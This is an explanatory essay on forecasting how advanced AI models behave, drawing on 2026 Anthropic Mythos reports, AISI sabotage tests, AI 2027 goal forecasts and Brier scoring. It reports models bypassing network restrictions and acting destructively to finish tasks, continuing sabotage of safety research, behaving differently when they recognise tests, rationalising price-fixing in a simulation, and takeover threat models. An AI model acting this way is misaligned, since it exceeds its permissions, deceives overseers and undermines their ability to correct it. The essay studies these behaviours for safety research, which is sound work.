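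The company is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal. Whenever the company saw the model bypass network restrictions in training, the model used the access only for its task. Bypassing restrictions in this way is a mild form of what Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts, since extra access helps with many different tasks. It also shows that a model can seek such access without an ambitious final goal.

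Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from misaligned actions by the model it covers as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It adds that a much more capable model with similar propensities would probably pose a higher risk, so developers must improve their safeguards faster to keep the risk low.

### What the first tests missed

Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent on internal systems, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours of alignment testing, which it had not done with earlier models. Specialists ran about a dozen checks. They replayed a week of real coding requests, looked for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, and tried to persuade it to steal the files needed to run a copy of it. They found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

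The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, when staff used the model for real work under monitoring. Anthropic gives several reasons why the tests missed it. The AI system that simulates users and tools has trouble imitating very long working sessions, where much of the worst behaviour occurred. Rare failures take many sessions to find. A small group of testers gives a model less varied work than a whole company does, and a 24-hour limit led the testers to look for blatant problems.

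This is a distribution shift with a known outcome. The tests correctly showed that the model behaved better than its predecessors on average, but they gave little warning of how serious the rare failures could be. Anthropic says it did not know how risky these versions were when it first used them internally. It caught the problems because the failures left traces, and it could still retrain the model.

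### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 in two forms. Selected partners got Mythos 5 itself, and the public got Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards that block some uses in biology and cybersecurity. A revised version, Mythos 5.1, followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version contains a new risk rating.

| Model | Measured alignment | Anthropic's rating of alignment risk |
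|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Better than all earlier models | Very low, but higher than before |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Slightly behind Mythos Preview | Unchanged |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Better than Mythos 5, slightly behind Opus 5 | Low |

Changes in measured behaviour did not match changes in rated risk. Mythos Preview behaved better than its predecessors but got a higher risk rating. Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse and reached many more people, but its rating stayed the same. The rating categories are broad, so the risk could change considerably and still be rated "very low".

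Mythos 5.1 also behaved better overall than Mythos 5, but its risk rating rose. Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In July, the company disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Earlier that month, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a separate test. METR's August investigation concluded that those agents' actions seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scorer worked.

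If METR is right, the agents in the Hugging Face incident resembled Mythos Preview in that both went past their limits to do well at an assigned task. The incidents also showed that testing can cause harm when a model's environment is less isolated than the testers believe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models records of work in which an AI had already begun to undermine safety research. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But it never undermined the research when it was not given such a record. AISI notes that models may never encounter these artificial records in real use, but that a model might start misbehaving on its own and then continue.

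Mythos 5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview, or better, on a public set of alignment tests. It was more capable overall but somewhat worse at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, so an ability that matters for safety can decline from one model to the next even as general capability rises. Mythos 5.1, however, is among the best at such tasks of the models Anthropic has tested.

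### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

Developers change a model's training and its capability at the same time. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview at several points to reduce reckless actions. An outside tester found that one unreleased version continued sabotaging research in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%. AISI's figure of 2% for the released model came from a new round of tests with different methods. A trend line through these figures and Mythos 5's 14% would mix the effects of capability, training and test design.

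The drop from 12% to 7% is still informative because both figures come from the same kind of test on two versions of the same model. These versions were probably closer in general ability than Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were. If so, training substantially changed a propensity without a comparable change in capability, just as instruction training changed PaLM's sycophancy.

If a model is used ten times as much, people should find about ten times as many rare failures, even if its failure rate stays the same. Seeing no failures is weak evidence when the expected rate is tiny. If a company sees no cover-ups in n independent sessions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is still about 3/n. For 300,000 sessions, that is 1 in 100,000, ten times the upper limit that Anthropic gives for all versions of Mythos Preview.

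Researchers can control for wider use by putting different models in the same situation. To compare Mythos 5 with other models, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a Claude model had acted destructively, cut them off just before the destructive step, and let each model continue for up to eight actions. A model tends to misbehave more when it continues its own bad session, so the researchers used sessions from several models and averaged the results. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were about equally likely to act destructively, and both were more likely to do so than Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Mythos 5's destructive actions tended to affect more people's work.

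This is better evidence than a count of incidents, and it partly supports the mountaineering analogy, since severity grew while likelihood stayed about the same. But another AI model, Opus 4.7, simulated many of the responses to the models' commands and judged the results. The researchers also chose situations that had already gone wrong once. Sessions like these make up only 1–2% of the total, so the test compares how models behave at dangerous moments but doesn't measure how often they reach them.

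### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, using a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short written descriptions. The researchers counted cases in which the descriptions referred to a test, even if the model had not mentioned one in its reasoning or answer. They found such cases in about 29% of transcripts from their main behavioural tests, but in only seven of about 2,700 responses from real coding work.

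To find out whether suspecting a test affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with that suspicion in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped more often with harmful requests. Even then, it behaved better than Opus 4.6 did without suppression. So recognising tests probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement over its predecessor.

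That conclusion depends on how well the suppression worked. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used three patterns related to suspicion, and only one clearly reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour. In the sessions that changed most, the model's written reasoning often identified a problem, but the model went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may do more to make the model act on a concern than to make it notice one.

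The company also compared three ways of measuring suspicion in Mythos 5: the written descriptions, direct readings of internal patterns, and the model's answers to a follow-up question about how realistic the situation seemed. The three agreed only weakly. They may measure different kinds of awareness, or some may be unreliable.

Asking a model directly to spot the test gives a clearer result. When AISI showed Mythos 5 pairs of real sessions and artificial copies, it picked the real one 84% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview, 78% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for Opus 4.7. Guessing would score 50%. The ability didn't rise consistently with general capability, since Opus 4.8 scored higher than the more capable Mythos Preview. A model that can spot a test when asked also may not check for one unprompted.

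A model that recognises it is being tested can behave worse than it would in real use, although people usually worry that it will behave better. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business simulations, told Fable 5 to compete with other AI models at running vending machines and said that the less profitable models would be shut down. Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. It called this unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" before going ahead, and at one point reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. It might have treated real customers better, but its willingness to rationalise is a bad sign either way.

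Making tests more realistic may only help up to a point, because some situations are inherently suspicious, such as a shopping assistant receiving an order for weapons-grade nuclear material. A model's behaviour in such a test should predict how it would handle a real order if it would be just as suspicious of that order, but the test could mislead if the model would take the real order at face value. Anthropic can't yet tell which is true because it has no reliable set of equally high-stakes real sessions to compare with its tests.

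### The argument from the first critical try

Some people think that none of this evidence would apply to the systems they are most worried about. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that there is a gap between the period before an AI can overpower humanity and the period after. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers usually make a new technology safe by letting it fail, studying the failures and fixing them.
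2. At some point, an AI system will for the first time be able to take control from humans if it tries.
3. No earlier system has had that option, so no record shows what a system does when it has it.
4. If the system takes control, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
5. So the methods that keep it safe have to work the first time, in a situation where nobody has tried them.

This could happen without a sharp left turn, in which capability leaps and alignment fails to keep up. Even if capability grew slowly, some system would be the first to have the option. The system also wouldn't need to be hostile to people before then. Like Bostrom's agent that calculates digits of pi, it might cooperate only while cooperating served its goal.

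The 2026 record illustrates some of the steps on a small scale. Mythos Preview passed its first tests, then failed in new ways when people gave it longer and more varied work. Anthropic was able to correct the model because the failures were survivable. Developers might not have that opportunity at the point Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

A low failure rate would not be enough to make a system safe if a single failure were irreversible. At one failure per million actions, a system that took ten million actions would almost certainly fail at least once. The rates for Mythos Preview count shortcuts that the model took to finish its tasks. A system that takes such shortcuts might never try to seize control, so these rates can't be used to calculate the risk of an irreversible failure of that kind.

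Carlsmith, writing about "first critical tries", distinguishes three situations that the argument can run together: one AI system might be able to take over alone, a group of systems might be able to do so only by cooperating, or many systems might each acquire power independently until people had lost control. He thinks it may be possible to avoid ever putting a single system in a position to take over, and that this is worth working towards. He considers the other two situations harder to avoid if capable AI agents work throughout the economy.

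His distinction weakens the second step, because whether such a moment arrives depends partly on what people build around the system. A model that could defeat today's security might still be unable to take over the world if defences were better and other AI systems were watching it. Developers would then have to show that those other systems wouldn't help it take over, which is a problem if they are copies of the same model.

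### Many small, checked steps

The main reply is that developers could avoid a gap by increasing capability gradually and checking each model before building the next. Each new system would face situations much like those its predecessor handled. Its failures would be slightly more serious, but people could still recover and learn from them.

Suppose a system goes through 20 upgrades, and each has a 99% chance of leaving its alignment intact. The chance that all 20 do so is about 82%. If developers catch and fix nine out of ten failures, the chance that an upgrade leaves an unfixed failure falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of getting through all 20 without one rises to about 98%.

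The calculation assumes that every check is equally reliable and that failures are independent. If all the checks leave out the same conditions, such as long working sessions, they could all miss the same kind of failure. More capable models may also become better at recognising the checks, which would make the later checks, the ones that matter most, the least reliable.

Small steps in general capability can also bring large changes in what a system can do. A model that scores only a few points higher on a capability index may be able to defeat a security barrier that stopped every previous model. To avoid such jumps, developers would have to keep the steps small for each dangerous ability, and they would need tests sensitive enough to detect when a model was close to acquiring one.

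Anthropic uses a version of the small-steps argument in its risk assessment. It believes its earlier models could not reliably have hidden consistent bad goals through extensive use, and it saw no signs of such goals. It therefore infers that its way of building models doesn't usually produce them, and that a similar new model probably lacks them too. This inference weakens as models get better at concealment, because the absence of warning signs is then less informative.

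The argument also weakens when a new model differs more from the old ones. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models, because the capability gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between previous releases.

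## Scenarios, expert panels and forecasts that can be scored

Forecasters can combine several weak sources of evidence when a new model differs too much from earlier ones to predict its behavior from theirs. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposed a way to do this in early 2022. He calls each source an "anchor".

### Weighing several anchors

Steinhardt expects future systems to gain abilities that nobody designed, simply because developers make the systems larger. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) adds thought experiments to two more familiar anchors for predicting AI behavior, current systems and humans. He then worked through one thought experiment in detail in *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022). He wrote that taking such experiments seriously often reveals future risks.

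Each anchor can mislead. Current systems provide real data but lack the abilities that a jump in capability would add. Humans have general intelligence, but their minds work differently from AI models. A thought experiment about an ideal optimizer, which always takes the best action for its goal, can cover abilities that nobody has observed. But it leaves out how developers train real systems, and they may never build anything like such an optimizer.

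Suppose we want the probability that a much more capable model will seriously deceive its overseers in its first year of use. The percentages below are invented:

| Anchor | What a forecaster using it might expect | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Current systems | Occasional lies to finish a task or hide a mistake, which monitors often catch | 5% |
| Humans | Lies when the gain is large and detection unlikely, though guilt restrains most people | 30% |
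| Ideal optimizer | Good behaviour while overseers can correct the model, then deception once it pays | 60% |

In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives each anchor a rough weight: 4 for current machine learning, 3 for complex systems, 2 for thought experiments, 0.5 for evolution, 0.4 for the economy, 0.3 for humans, and 0.2 or less each for corporations, biological systems and non-human animals. He averages across anchors because successful forecasters usually draw on many worldviews and reference classes, and he gives more weight to the anchors that best match the question. Evolution, humans and non-human animals, which supply most of the popular analogies, together get about 8% of the total weight.

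With his weights for the three anchors in the table, the estimate is:

(4 × 5% + 2 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%) ÷ 6.3 = 24%

Without the thought experiment, the estimate would be 7%, so most of it comes from the anchor with the least data behind it. The average also combines different kinds of deception. A test that catches small, frequent lies could confirm the forecast based on current systems, but it would provide no evidence about a model that is waiting for a better opportunity.

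### Candidate goals for a much more capable system

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of AI development up to the arrival of superintelligence. They aimed for predictive accuracy and made the scenario concrete, even though that meant describing only one of many possible futures. To decide how its AI systems would behave, they had to consider what goals those systems would have.

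Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, discusses the goals of Agent-3, a fictional model that does the work of human engineers ten times faster. Its developers spend about 95% of their research effort on making it more capable, and other AI systems do most of the grading in its training. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated the chance that various goals would feature prominently in its behaviour:

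| Goal | Reason to expect it | Reason to doubt it | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' written rules | Developers train the model to follow them | Training may reward seeming honest over being honest | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | A capable model can understand their intentions | It may understand them without adopting them | 15% | 30% | 40% |
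| A distorted version of either | Helpfulness is easier to check than honesty, so only some of the rules may stick | A misaligned model may not think in terms of the rules at all | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward itself | Trying to get rewarded may be the best way to get rewarded | Few people are obsessed with their own reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or aims useful for many goals | Many such goals would earn high reward in training | So would the intended goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
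| Something else | Most possible goals are of this kind | It is hard to explain why training would produce any particular one | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Kokotajlo gives an example of how training could distort a goal. Suppose Agent-3's rules require it to act in humanity's best interests, and it concludes that slower AI development would be better for humanity. If it stops work to complain, it completes fewer tasks and earns less reward. Training would therefore push it towards the convenient belief that its assigned work is good for humanity. It would still follow the rule in some sense, but not the one its developers meant.

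A model could also combine goals. All three forecasters gave at least an 80% probability to an "if-else compromise", in which the model pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in others. Kokotajlo compares this to a company with a humanitarian mission that chooses whatever is most profitable unless the choice blatantly conflicts with the mission. Someone who had only watched the company make ordinary decisions might not discover that it had any goal besides profit. He also suggests that an AI's goals may be stable only in familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, it might remain highly competent but act unpredictably.

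Each forecaster's first six percentages add up to 250% or more, because several goals can matter at once. We therefore can't use them directly in the sum over possible goals, which needs categories that don't overlap. The forecasters also differ widely. For example, Kokotajlo's probability that reward is a prominent goal is ten times Larsen's.

*AI 2027* gives Agent-3 a heavily distorted version of its rules and gives Agent-3's successor a combination of proxies and generally useful aims. In an interview on AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any specific guess is probably wrong. Readers who treat the story as the forecast will therefore be more confident than its writers.

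### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

In early 2026, the team compared the scenario with what had happened. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the individual results were:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
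| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged across categories to keep that subject from dominating. A plain average of the individual predictions is 75%, and their median is 84%. The grade for time horizons also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the team's originally published graph, which contained an error.

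The team did not grade its claims about AI behaviour in this way. It had predicted that a leading model in late 2025 would often be sycophantic and would lie in a few rigged demonstrations to get better ratings. It had also predicted that real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. The team named one possible counterexample, in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". But it couldn't say whether this counted, because the prediction covered only behaviour that users had not encouraged, and users had partly prompted Grok.

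Researchers can measure how often a model flatters users or hides a failed task. *AI 2027* could have predicted a rate for such behavior on a particular test, as it did for software repair. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong, which is too pessimistic about these narrower claims.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say that a less detailed scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 correctly anticipated chatbots, step-by-step reasoning, export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The list is impressive, but it includes only successes, and they concern technology, spending and policy. It is much weaker evidence that he can predict what an AI will do when it has a choice.

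### Starting from a reference class

A forecaster can start from how often an outcome occurred in a reference class of similar cases, then adjust for what is different about the new case. Her starting point then doesn't depend on how vivid a story is, though she still has to choose the class.

For example, in AISI's sabotage tests, Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14% of the time, and three other Claude models did so 1% or 2% of the time. Suppose we want the chance that the next Claude model's rate will be at least 10%. Laplace's rule gives these estimates:

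| Reference class | Models at 10% or more | Estimate for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| All four models | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| Mythos models only | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Opus models only | 0 of 2 | 25% |

The forecaster might choose 33% and then lower it to 20%, because Anthropic knows about Mythos 5's result and may train its next models to behave differently. With only four cases, that adjustment matters about as much as the data. A capability jump makes the problem worse, because the cases most like the new model have the shortest record.

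### What expert panels have forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a group of specialists about AI in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's first report, from November 2025, covers AI's capabilities, adoption and impact. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts disagreed strongly about particular achievements. Asked whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (a set of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, a quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

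The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. After months of structured discussion, the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether the specialists' knowledge of AI or the superforecasters' skill at forecasting should count for more.

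Forecasts of capability have had mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025. It reached 81%. The respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half of the actual figure.

One bad input can make a careful model's forecast wrong, as happened with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on the AI 2027 grades, she was close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by 200%. Her figure came mainly from a study of how much less computation researchers needed over time to match AlexNet's performance at image recognition. They had already made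 the easy gains on that task, so progress there was slower than at the frontier of AI.

A comparable forecasting record for AI behaviour is hard to find. The results above concern test scores, money and computing inputs, and someone could predict all of these well without being able to predict how often a model will deceive its overseers.

### Gaps in the methods

Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can check forecasts of AGI's arrival, because it hasn't happened. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Forecasters who do well on precise, short-term questions also may not do well on vague, long-term ones. A forecaster who correctly predicts how several similar models behave could still be wrong about the first model after a jump in capability.

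The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Questions about behaviour could have the same problem, because some experts would call a model deceptive if it left a failed test out of its report, while others would do so only if it deliberately lied.

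Few outsiders have tried to reproduce the most influential forecasting models or to test their assumptions. Conflicts of interest can also affect the benchmarks used to check forecasts. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced its own results on the benchmark.

A forecast can also affect what it predicts. Chip companies used Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double at a regular rate, as a planning target. Forecasts of AI behaviour might have a more direct effect, because they could end up in a model's training data. Kokotajlo cites a preliminary experiment in which training a model on documents about AI systems gaming their rewards made the model more likely to game its own. A published warning could therefore make the behaviour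 it describes more likely. It could also prompt developers to prevent the behaviour, and the forecast might then look wrong even though it was useful.

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a forecast changes under different policies. Forecasters could, for example, predict an AI system's behaviour with and without a particular safety training method. Only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored, but comparing the two shows how much difference the forecaster expects the method to make.

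### Writing and scoring a question

People can score a behavioural forecast if it specifies a class of models, a test, a threshold and a date. For example:

*Will the first new Mythos model that Anthropic releases in 2027 continue sabotaging safety research in at least 10% of AISI's trials, using the same records and conditions as for Mythos 5, according to results published by 31 December 2027?*

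The question should also fix the number of trials, because chance alone could push a small sample past 10%. If Anthropic releases no such model or AISI publishes no result, the organisers would normally cancel the question. Cancelling could bias the record if bad results are less likely to be published.

The Brier rule scores a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

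The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20% gets (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the model passes the threshold and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't. If she really believes the chance is 20%, she expects an average score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Saying 0% would raise that average to 0.20 and saying 50% to 0.25, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

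A score of 0.64 on one question doesn't show that she was wrong, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Suppose she says 20% on 100 questions. If 20 of the events happen, her average score is 0.16. If 50 happen, it is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% every time. But 100 questions about the same model are not independent tests, since one mistake about its training could spoil most of her answers.

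To learn whether anyone can predict how AI will behave after a large capability gain, organisers would have to collect forecasts before each major release, then separately score the forecasts for models that turned out to be unusually large advances. Such releases are rare, so the record would grow slowly.

Scoring helps least with irreversible events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance that a new system will seize control, and another gives 10%. If the system doesn't seize control, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, but this single result is weak evidence of whose estimate was better. If it does, there may be no people left to use the scores.
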